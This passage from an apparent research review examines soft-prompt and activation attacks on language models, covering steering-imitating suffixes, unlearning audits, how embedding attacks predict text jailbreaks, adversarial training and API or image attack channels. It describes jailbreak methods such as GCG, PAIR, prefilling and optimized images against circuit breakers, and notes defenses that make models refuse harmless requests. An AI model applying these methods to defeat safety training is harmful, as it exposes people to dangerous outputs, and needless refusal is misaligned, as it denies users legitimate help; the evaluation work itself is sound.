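It is unclear how far this carries over to refusal. Getting a harmful answer may be harder, because the answer must be specific and coherent, while a reply without rivers can say almost anything. It may also be easier, because a refusal often depends on the first few words, while a topic can come up anywhere in a reply.

### Inputs that imitate a steering vector

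If an input can have the same effect as subtracting the refusal vector, it might also cancel a defense that adds it. Akar (2026), in a bachelor's thesis called *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, looked for such inputs. The search works like GCG but drops the target string. Akar adds a steering vector to the activations at the fixed tokens that follow the user's message in a chat, records the result at four layers, and then looks for a 20-token suffix that produces the same activations with no steering:

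$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \| a_{\ell,p} - t_{\ell,p} \|_2^2$$

Here $a_{\ell,p}$ is the activation the suffix produces at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the steered activation it should match.

Akar first used a vector that makes models answer in German. On Gemma-2-2B, the vector worked on 90% of English prompts and the text suffixes on 86.7%. On three other models, the suffixes worked on 96.7% to 100%. Akar also tried soft prompts on two models. At the lower of two strengths, they worked on 96.7% of prompts on Gemma, compared with 53.3% for text, and on 93.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 80% for text. Replacing each soft vector with the nearest real token gave no German answers.

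Text suffixes imitated the removal of refusal less well. On Gemma, subtracting the refusal vector from the activations at those positions produced harmful answers to 50% of 22 requests, according to HarmBench's judge. The suffixes did so for 27.3%, and ordinary GCG in the same set-up for 13.6%. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GCG did better than the suffixes, with 50% against 40.9%. With only 22 requests, these gaps amount to a few answers each. The suffixes removed refusal phrases from 90.9% of answers on both models, but many of those answers were not judged harmful.

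Akar didn't run the soft-prompt version for refusal, and none of the target models had a steering defense. To beat a defense that adds the refusal vector, a suffix would have to cancel the addition and then push further in the other direction. The suffixes matched the target less well as the required push grew, so text attacks may struggle against such a defense. The German results suggest that soft prompts would work better.

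Image attacks give stronger evidence that an input can reproduce an edit to activations. Chen and colleagues steered the language part of a model that accepts images, recorded its activations on 50 harmful prompts, and optimized an image to make the unsteered model's activations match the recorded ones. They tested the image on 200 other harmful prompts. On a version of LLaVA with circuit breakers, two judges gave the image attack average scores of 0.81 and 0.92, close to the 0.88 and 0.96 for direct steering. Without an attack, both scores were 0.01 or lower.

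Zou and colleagues found in 2024 that circuit breakers resisted images optimized to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Attacks that instead matched the activations of a steered model got past the same kind of defense, so optimizing for a target string may also be a poor way to attack defenses that steer activations.

### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make vectors that steer three chat models toward compliance or toward answering in JSON. Steering raised the success rates of PAIR and two similar text attacks, in some cases to nearly 99%. They think that the vectors make the models less likely to open with a refusal, and that the rest of the answer follows from the opening.

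Vectors that a developer adds at the same layer sum, so a formatting vector that points partly away from refusal would cancel part of a refusal vector. An attacker would then have less to overcome. Xiong and colleagues didn't steer toward refusal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of refusal steering would need few new tools. An evaluator would optimize a soft prompt with signed gradient steps through the steered model, then run the same search on the unsteered model as a control. If the attack succeeded on every request for both models, as happened with circuit breakers, the evaluator could raise the steering strength and record how many steps the attack needs at each setting and how many harmless requests the model still answers. For AlphaSteer, a second run should add the score $w \cdot h$ to the loss.

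A fixed refusal vector will most likely fail, since four free vectors were enough to undo a similar vector for topics on SmolLM3. The result for AlphaSteer is harder to predict. Its score depends on the input, which gives an attacker a way to turn the steering down, but Sheng and colleagues found that this dependence also made a text search harder.

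## Does a successful soft prompt uncover behavior or insert it?

Suppose a developer trains a model to forget the rivers of France, and an evaluator then optimizes a soft prompt until the model answers "The Loire". This doesn't necessarily show that the training failed, because the same kind of search could probably have made the model answer "The Nile". A soft prompt contains thousands of free numbers. If adjusting them can produce almost any output, a successful attack may reflect the attack's strength more than the knowledge left in the model.

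### How much text one vector can dictate

Fort measured this in 2023. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, he fed models random tokens, picked a random string of tokens as the target, and optimized a change to the embeddings of the first few input tokens for 300 steps. The attack succeeded only if the model reproduced the whole target exactly. No model could have learned these random strings, so every correct token had to come from the attacker's numbers. The longest target that the attack could force half the time followed a simple rule:

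$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of input vectors the attacker controls, $f$ is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and $n$ is the number of inputs, each with its own target, that the same change must work for. The multiplier $\kappa$ depends on the model.

For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, an attacker who controls one input vector can dictate about 128 output tokens ($\kappa \approx 128$). That vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so 128 tokens take about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore uses roughly 16 bits of input for every bit of output. Text gives far less control. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, while one freely chosen vector dictated 24.

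An attacker can encode even more in a soft prompt for a larger model. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimized a single vector that made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of prose almost perfectly, or 792 tokens of random words. The limit was the same for old books and for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model didn't need to have seen the text before.

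Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used this as an objection to testing unlearned models with soft prompts. They optimized soft prompts to make Llama 2 produce the answers in TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. A version trained on TOFU needed 2.95 vectors on average. Versions that were trained on it and then unlearned part of it needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the original Llama 2, which had never seen TOFU, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. An evaluator who tested only the unlearned models would have concluded that they still knew the answers, but the attack also worked on a model that had never seen them.

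### Three ways to rule out forced answers

Because Fort's rule divides by $n$, the first control is to use one soft prompt for many requests. The table applies the rule to attack sizes from *Soft Prompt Threats*, using the multiplier for Pythia-1.4B. Fort tested at most eight vectors and eight inputs, so every row but the first is an extrapolation.

| Vectors | Requests sharing them | Tokens the attacker can dictate per request |
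|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 20 | 1 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 130 | about 1 |
| 20 | 130 | about 20 |

One vector shared by 130 requests has almost no room for answers, but 20 vectors could still hold a short fact for each request. The evaluator therefore also has to test the soft prompt on requests that the search never used. If the model answers those correctly, the answers came from its weights or from some pattern that the requests share, because the search couldn't have stored them in the vectors. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* cites Fort's result as the reason for using universal attacks in all its experiments.

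The second control is to leave the answer out of the target string. If the target is "Sure, here is a river in France:", the loss never rewards the word "Loire", so optimization doesn't push the vectors to encode it, whatever their capacity. Chen and colleagues put the whole answer in the target. Their result is a good argument against that design, but it doesn't show that an attack with an answer-free target would also "recover" facts from a model that never learned them.

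The third control is to score only the text after the target. This matters most when the target contains part of the answer, as the 16 target tokens in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* did, because a judge who graded those tokens would be grading the attacker's text.

With these controls in place, a soft prompt might still insert the willingness to answer. Lester and colleagues showed that a few trained vectors can teach a frozen model a task, and "agree to every request" is a simple task. But the details of an answer to an unseen request have to come from outside the soft prompt. For a dangerous request, the defense is supposed to protect those details.

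### The Harry Potter test

Schwinn and colleagues used all three controls when they attacked a Llama 2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers that a keyword search could detect, and paired each question with an affirmative opening that didn't reveal the answer. The unlearned model answered two of the questions (3.6%), while the original Llama 2 answered 19 (34.5%).

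The table shows the percentage of questions that the unlearned model answered under attack. In the rows marked "all layers", the software also converted the activations of the intermediate layers into text and counted any right answers there.

| Attack | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft prompt per question, final output | 20.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| One soft prompt per question, all layers | 25.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
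| Universal soft prompt, final output | 25.5 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Universal soft prompt, all layers | 30.9 | 30.9 | 25.5 |

Twenty vectors did worse than one in every row, and universal soft prompts did better than individual ones. If the soft prompts were inserting answers, the reverse should have happened, because more vectors and fewer questions per soft prompt both give the attacker more room to encode each answer. The results are what one would expect if the model still held some of the facts and a heavily optimized soft prompt mostly interfered with recalling them.

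The held-out test points the same way, though it is small. Schwinn and colleagues optimized a universal soft prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, and the best version got 28.6% right, about 12 questions. When they optimized on half the questions, the best score on the other half was only 17.9%, so these numbers are noisy. The answers are also suggestive. Without an attack, the model called Hagrid's giant spider "Sprinkles", but under attack it eventually gave the right name, Aragog, which would be hard to guess.

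### Why 38.2% isn't more than the model ever knew

The 30.9% is not directly comparable to the original model's 34.5%, because Schwinn and colleagues counted the two differently. The original model got one try per question. The attack ran for 100 iterations, and a question counted as answered if the right keyword appeared in the output of any iteration. In single iterations where the attack had triggered the agreeing opening, the success rate averaged 9.7%, up from 3.6% before the attack but still far below 34.5%.

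Repeated sampling can also produce the right keyword without an attack. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model at a high temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. The right keyword appeared at least once for 27.8% of the questions. This figure is slightly inflated because they chose the best of five temperatures using the same questions, but it is nearly as high as the soft prompt's.

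Combining the soft prompts with this sampling gave 38.2%. This doesn't show that the attack recovered more about Harry Potter than the model knew before unlearning, because the attacked model had many tries and the original model had one. A fair comparison would give the original model the same number of tries and the same attack. It would also include a model never trained on the books, to show how many keywords turn up by chance.

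Schwinn and colleagues defend the cumulative count by arguing that a model that must keep a secret shouldn't reveal it on any attempt. That is reasonable for a privacy test, where someone can check a leaked address or phone number. The count is less informative about an attacker who wants to learn something. An attacker who doesn't know the spider's name would have a hundred outputs, most of them wrong, and no way to tell which one to believe.

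In a similar experiment, Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on TOFU's invented authors, used two methods to make it forget 1% of the data, and attacked it with the fixed target "Sure, the answer is". They scored answers by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The score rose from 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods to between 0.49 and 0.54, and a universal soft prompt reached 0.52 on questions it hadn't been optimized on. But an answer can share words with the reference by repeating the question in a full sentence, without getting the fact right. The attack may have restored some facts, or it may have made a damaged model write normal sentences again. Running the same attack on a model that had never seen TOFU would help distinguish these explanations.

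### When unseen questions aren't enough

A soft prompt can do well on unseen questions without recovering any knowledge, if the questions have something in common that it can exploit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) could test this unusually well in *Deep Ignorance* because they had trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology, so there was little knowledge to uncover. They optimized universal changes to the activations at five depths, starting with layer 0, to make the models answer 32 biology questions correctly, then tested the changes on other questions.

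The attack was effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. On the full version of WMDP-Bio, the biology test they used, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. But the attack still worked on the questions left after they removed those that other models could answer from the options alone.

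Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found the same dependence on format with a text attack. They put an optimized 100-token prefix in front of each WMDP-Bio question given to a model that had unlearned the subject. The model got 53.9% right when it only had to pick a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

They also argue that even a text prefix can carry new knowledge into a model. By their estimate, a 100-token prefix holds about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to store the answers needed to score 55% on the test. To check this, they trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the test questions, then used it to optimize a prefix on seven questions. The prefix raised the score of the original model, which had not memorized the questions, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

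This result shows that a prefix can raise a score without undoing any unlearning, since nobody had made the original model forget anything. It is weaker evidence that the prefix contained the answers, because the search used only seven of well over a thousand questions, and a prefix that taught the model to exploit the test's format would have had the same effect. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit how much information an attack may put into the model, which they call an "injection budget", and report results in several answer formats.

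Sometimes an evaluator can rule out insertion. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), a model that had unlearned the subject of the WMDP-Bio benchmark through a method called ELM answered around 30% of the questions correctly. Adding Hindi filler text to the prompt raised this to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the model before unlearning. The filler can't supply the answers, so the model must still have had much of the knowledge. An evaluator who finds a weakness with a soft prompt could look for a plain-text prompt that exposes the same knowledge, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

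### Correct answers or just compliant ones?

Even an answer that comes entirely from the model's weights can be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether models hallucinate more when an attack is optimized to make them begin by agreeing. HarmBench's judge doesn't check accuracy either, so the 100% success rate against circuit breakers doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

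It is hard to grade instructions for something dangerous, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made harmless questions forbidden. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about math or biology, jailbroke them, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

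Accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model didn't refuse. If a model solves 80% of math problems normally and 20% of those it answers under attack, the tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 75%. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy only slightly, while PAIR, which rewrites the request, had a tax of up to 92% on math.

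Better models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 text jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Many of these jailbreaks put the request in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. A soft prompt leaves the request readable, so it avoids that problem, but it can push a model into repetition or off-topic text. The figures for text jailbreaks therefore can't replace a measurement with soft prompts.

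*Model Tampering Attacks* and *Deep Ignorance* both use WMDP-Bio to measure accuracy under attacks on embeddings or activations. This benchmark tests whether a model can pick out a fact, which is easier than writing a long set of instructions with no serious mistakes. The method of Nikolić and colleagues would suit a test of the harder skill. A developer could train circuit breakers to disrupt answers to math problems, optimize a soft prompt to make the model begin by agreeing to answer, and count how many of the resulting solutions are correct.

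## How well do embedding attacks predict attacks made of text?

Most people who try to jailbreak a model can only type, so an embedding-space attack helps to judge their chances only if its results carry over to text. Part of the connection follows from logic. A soft prompt of 20 vectors can take any value, including the embeddings of 20 real tokens, so every 20-token suffix is also a soft prompt. Let $E$ be the set of all matrices with 20 rows, $T$ the set of those whose rows all come from the embedding table, and $\mathcal{L}(p)$ the loss with $p$ appended to the request. Then

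$$\min_{p \in E} \mathcal{L}(p) \;\le\; \min_{p \in T} \mathcal{L}(p).$$

The best soft prompt is at least as good as the best suffix of the same length, whether the attacker measures the loss or counts harmful answers. If no 20-vector soft prompt gets a harmful answer to a request, no 20-token suffix can. If GCG breaks a request with a 20-token suffix but a 20-vector embedding attack in the same place fails, the embedding search must have missed a soft prompt that works.

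The guarantee is narrow, however. It doesn't cover a suffix of 200 tokens or a conversation over several turns, nor does it cover a rewording of the request, because rewording changes vectors that an appended soft prompt leaves alone. A size limit on the attack weakens the guarantee further. If each vector has to stay close to the embedding of an existing token, nearly all other text is out of reach, and the attack no longer includes text attacks as a special case.

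Nobody can check by brute force how well embedding attacks predict text attacks. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about $10^{102}$ different 20-token suffixes, far too many to try. The space of soft prompts is even larger. A 20-vector soft prompt for the same model consists of 81,920 continuous numbers, which at 16 bits each can carry about 1.3 million bits, while a 20-token suffix carries at most 340. Soft prompts are still easier to search because they have usable gradients, but a failed search of either space doesn't show that no successful attack exists.

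Unconstrained embedding attacks break nearly every open model that researchers have tried them on, so the premise that no such attack works is usually false, and the argument gives no assurance against text attacks.

### Why soft prompts rarely survive conversion to words

A successful soft prompt doesn't imply that any text would work. The obvious way to turn one into text is to replace each vector with the nearest entry in the embedding table. The toy model from earlier shows what can go wrong. Its search ended at the point $(1.2, -0.7)$, where "Sure" had become slightly more likely than "Sorry". Suppose the vocabulary contains an exclamation mark and two words:

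| Input | Position | Distance from the soft prompt | Score | Likelier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | (1.2, −0.7) | 0 | 0.25 | Sure |
| First word | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.28 | −0.25 | Sorry |
| Exclamation mark | (0.5, 0) | 0.99 | −1.50 | Sorry |
| Second word | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.55 | 0.30 | Sure |

Rounding an embedding attack to the nearest word makes the model refuse again, even though a word much further away would have worked. A failed conversion to text is therefore weak evidence that no text attack exists.

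Rounding is riskier in a real model because it moves all 20 vectors at once, to a combination the search didn't cover. It can also undo the attack, as it did with Li and colleagues' edited requests and Akar's soft prompts for German answers.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, call this loss the projection gap. They narrowed it by starting from mixtures of real tokens and gradually forcing each mixture toward a single token. On small models, their attack succeeded more often than GCG and ran 33 times faster. Larger models resisted both methods, but the team had little compute, so a longer search might have done better. In their tests, an earlier method that rounds to real tokens at every step performed poorly on jailbreaks.

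### Do models that resist one attack resist the other?

Even if every model has a weakness somewhere in embedding space, models that are harder to break there might also be harder to break with text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tests this on 65 models. The team used eight methods, including RR, to make Llama-3-8B unlearn dangerous biology knowledge, saved eight checkpoints per method, and added one model that others had released.

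They attacked each model in 11 ways and recorded how much each attack raised its score on WMDP-Bio. Five of the attacks used text, including GCG, PAIR and a human-written prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings, perturbing its activations at layer 5, deleting 15% of its weights or fine-tuning it in one of three ways.

Unlike the soft prompts in *Soft Prompt Threats*, the embedding attack edited the vectors of a fixed sentence that introduces every test question. The size of the edits was limited, and one set of edits had to work for all questions. The attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, while GCG took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. Because of the size limit, the subset argument doesn't apply, so only experiments can show whether the attack's results agree with those of text attacks.

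The team then arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, giving more weight to models that had forgotten the biology without losing other abilities. Three principal components (weighted combinations of the columns) accounted for 89% of the variation. That would not have happened if the 11 attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses. The 89% probably overstates how much the attacks agree, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. The team acknowledges that the 65 points aren't independent and uses its p-values only as a rough guide.

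The results of the embedding attack correlated positively with those of the best text attack on each model, as did the results of the activation attack, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text. But text attacks correlated far more strongly with each other, at 0.78 to 0.97. The best predictor of how well a typical text attack would do was another text attack, and adding tampering attacks didn't consistently improve the prediction.

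Tampering attacks were more useful for predicting the worst case, meaning the highest success rate of any text attack on a model. With four predictors, adding tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83. The most accurate set of three attacks combined the embedding attack with PAIR and BEAST, a text attack that builds a suffix token by token. This is a weak reason to prefer the embedding attack to other kinds of tampering, because it appears in only two of the five best sets and all five have almost identical errors.

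A harder test used a text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The attack was meant to stand in for an unforeseen one, and only the team members from the institute knew how it worked. Correlations with this attack were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated clearly with it. The embedding attack helped predict published attacks but was much worse at predicting this one.

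The fine-tuning attacks that used biology texts worked better as an upper bound on text attacks than as a predictor of them. The stronger of the two matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and beat the institute's attack on 60. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate would learn more from these attacks than from the embedding attack.

The team repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight tuned to refuse harmful requests and one tuned to comply with everything. This time they found no clear correlation between tampering and text attacks. With nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The tampering results did correlate with Cascade, a multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs, but that finding comes from the same nine models.

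In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested 33 open models, mostly small ones, on 300 harmful requests. For each request, they tried 727 prompts from six text attacks and counted the request as broken if any prompt worked. The text attacks took about 29 minutes per request on a high-end GPU, compared with five seconds for an embedding attack and one second for the plain request.

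The embedding attack's success rates had a linear correlation of 0.87 with those of the full set of text attacks. But plain requests ranked the models better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with the text attacks, while neither the embedding attack nor prefilling exceeded 0.90. The embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests only when the evaluator used fewer than 50 requests. Robust models almost never answer a plain harmful request, so small samples of these requests can't separate them. A model that answers 1% of such requests will score zero on a sample of 20 about 82% of the time, but only 5% of the time on a sample of 300.

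Plain requests rank models well, which helps evaluators with small budgets. This result also makes the embedding attack look less distinctive, since much of what the attack measures may be how strongly a model refuses in general. The comparison used only text attacks that were public at the time, and the UK institute's results suggest that unfamiliar attacks are harder to predict.

### When every model fails

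The correlation between two sets of scores is undefined if every model gets the same score in either set, because the formula divides by each set's standard deviation. This would happen if every model scored 100%, as models with and without circuit breakers did under Schwinn and Geisler's attack.

The embedding attacks that predicted the results of text attacks were weaker. One had a size limit, and Beyer and colleagues judged a single deterministic answer for each input, while Schwinn and Geisler judged 20. An evaluator has to choose between testing the worst case and predicting text attacks, because the settings that suit a worst-case test erase the differences between models.

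Graded measures, such as the number of steps the attack needs, could show some of these differences. *Soft Prompt Threats* reports that attacks needed ten times as many steps against models with circuit breakers. But the count depends on the step size, and a defense that merely distorts the gradients would also raise it.

Another measure is the loss after a fixed number of steps, which still varies when every attack succeeds. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Google's Gemma model with different settings and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss of embedding attacks during training and the loss of GCG attacks after training. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all versions of one model, so this is weak evidence at best.

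The size of the smallest successful edit, the standard measure for image classifiers, may be the least useful one for language models, because the attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* broke every defense with almost no change to the embeddings. The 33-model comparison used only success rates, so it remains open whether the number of steps or the loss would predict text attacks better.

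### Training on perturbations, testing on text

Defenders have their own version of the question. If robustness to vectors carries over to text, developers could train models against cheap embedding attacks instead of GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed this as continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful request $x$, ten signed gradient steps find a perturbation $\delta$ of its embeddings that makes a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ more likely. The training then updates the weights to minimize

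$$\log P(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x + \delta),$$

where $y$ is a refusal. This makes the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely while the perturbation is in place. A further term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

CAT limited the perturbation of each token to 5% to 10% of the length of an average embedding. A GCG suffix lies far outside that limit, so there was no logical reason to expect robustness to GCG, but CAT still provided some. It lowered the average success rate of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all five models, although PAIR still succeeded often on two of them. On Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests, compared with 40% for the GCG-trained R2D2, which took at least 299 times as much computation to train. The perturbations mattered, because fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without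 them did not improve robustness.

Training with a narrow set of requests had a side effect. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that both their models and R2D2 tended to refuse commands but answer polite requests, whether or not the requests were harmful. For example, R2D2 would refuse a command to tell a story but explain how to build a bomb when asked politely.

LAT perturbs activations instead of embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, only at the prompt's token positions, with a separate size limit for each layer. They reasoned that activations represent a request more abstractly than embeddings do, so training there might affect the mechanisms that produce a harmful answer.

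On Llama-3-8B, refusal training with perturbations cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%, and of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training alone cut GCG to 3.9% and prefilling to 13.5% but raised PAIR to 14.3%. The perturbations covered both embeddings and activations, so the results don't show which kind helped. Sheshadri and colleagues also jailbroke the model by hand, and they warn that in some cases most of the successes their judge counted may be false positives.

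Later evaluations used more varied text attacks and found larger gaps. *MixAT* (2025) compares defenses on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives the ASR on Llama-3-8B in percent. PAP rephrases a request with persuasion techniques, and TAP extends PAIR. The last row counts a request as broken if any attack worked.

| Attack | No defense | CAT | LAT, released model | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
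| GCG | 47.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| AutoDAN | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| PAP | 45.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 47.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| At least one attack | 90.0 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 25.0 |

CAT nearly eliminated successful GCG and human-written jailbreaks but did nothing against TAP and PAIR. The MixAT paper attributes such gaps to the training examples, since most perturbed embeddings match no valid text. MixAT therefore rephrases the request first and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version, so that the search starts from text an attacker could write. This worked well against rewording, but GCG succeeded more often than it did against CAT. The paper also reports training a LAT model with the published code. At least one attack succeeded against that model on 67.5% of requests, so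 the 40% in the table may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

All three defenses made the model refuse more harmless requests. Compliance on XSTest fell from 98.0% to 63.6% with LAT, 48.4% with CAT and 40.0% with MixAT, so some of the gain in robustness probably comes from refusing more of everything. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem separately, after training. A small classifier detects harmless requests that look harmful, and the method shifts their activations toward those of ordinary requests while the model runs.

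The amount of computation is the other practical problem, even without GCG in the training loop. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that searching for perturbations takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed and trained only a tiny correction to the activations, which cut the computation per step by 29.6% but moderately reduced robustness. They also found that correcting the activations at the last token alone leaves a model exposed to suffix attacks, because attention carries the disturbance over from earlier tokens. They tested text classifiers, so the results may not hold for chat models.

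The clearest evidence on what carries over to text comes from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026). They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally come before a given harmful answer. These prompts broke Llama-3-8B on 88% of requests after CAT, 94% after LAT and 77% after a version of MixAT that also trains on GCG. Circuit breakers did no better.

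CAT failed even though Hu and colleagues had removed the size limit from its perturbations. In principle, this let the search reach any text of the same length as the original request, including a rewording. Each search takes a few steps from one request and finds one weak point, and the training repairs only the weak points that searches find. A model trained this way to refuse "Name a river in France" may still answer a question about the trade routes of Roman Gaul.

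Hu and colleagues therefore trained on the diffusion model's prompts, with and without perturbing their embeddings. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Best-of-N retries a request with random changes to its spelling and capitalization.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | No defense | CAT | Varied prompts only | Varied prompts and perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
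| Best-of-N | 99 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 98 | 88 | 23 | 32 |
| At least one attack | 100 | 88 | 88 | 36 |

The fourth row favors the combined method, which was trained on prompts from the same procedure as the attack. PAIR's 13% against CAT is also far below the 70% in the MixAT comparison. That comparison used different requests, a different judge and a differently trained CAT model, so neither number is strong evidence of how well PAIR works against CAT.

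The contrast between the two middle columns is harder to explain away. Training on embedding perturbations made the model robust to attacks that garble the text of a request, such as GCG and Best-of-N, but did little against fluent prompts that seek the same answer in a different way. Training on varied prompts did the reverse. If an embedding attack tests the same kind of robustness that perturbation training builds, its results should predict robustness to odd suffixes and misspellings better than robustness to repeated rephrasing.

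## Do embedding attacks overstate the risk of models reached only through an API?

A customer who can only send text can't use a soft prompt, but many interfaces accept more than text. Some take images, some let customers train a model on their own examples, and some server software accepts embeddings directly. The table sorts deployments by what an attacker controls.

| Deployment | What the attacker controls | Embedding-space attack |
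|---|---|---|
| Chat window or text API | Text, and sometimes a few extra settings | Impossible |
| Text plus images or audio | Text, and signals that pass through an encoder | Approximate |
| Server that accepts embeddings | The input vectors | Possible, if the attacker can find good vectors |
| Tuning service | Training examples | Approximate, because the provider runs the search |
| Open or leaked weights | Everything | Possible |

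### Text interfaces and their extra settings

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a chat window, which shows only the model's replies, from an API, which may also report token probabilities or let the user edit the model's earlier replies.

Token probabilities can partly replace gradients. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) added a suffix to a prompt template and searched at random for changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word. Embedding attacks use gradients to maximize nearly the same quantity, but the random search needs only the probabilities that the API reports. Their attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o was 100%, as judged by GPT-4. Token probabilities weren't available for the Claude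 models of the time, so they reused prompts from other models or wrote the start of the reply themselves.

Zou and colleagues noted in 2024 that Claude's API allowed this kind of prefilling, and that major providers let callers force a reply to begin with a chosen tool call. Providers can withdraw these features, so a text-only model's exposure depends partly on which ones its provider offers.

### Images as a limited continuous channel

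A model that accepts images uses a vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors, and processes these vectors alongside the text. An attacker can therefore change the vectors indirectly by changing the pixels. A 336 by 336 pixel color image contains 338,688 numbers, about four times as many as a 20-vector soft prompt for Llama-3-8B, but the attacker can reach only the vectors that the encoder can produce. Audio gives attackers a similar channel, since a recording is also a long list of numbers.

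Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers through this channel on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open model that accepts images. They optimized each picture for 1,000 steps to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, changing each color value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 133 harmful requests, labeled by hand, the model with circuit breakers complied with 84% fewer requests than the original.

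The limit of 32 is a convention from research on image classifiers. Someone who uploads a picture to jailbreak a chat model has no reason to keep it recognizable, so the limit makes the test easier for the defense than a real attack would be. The attack's objective was also weak, since Chen, Dong and Xie later got past circuit breakers on a version of LLaVA with images that imitate steering.

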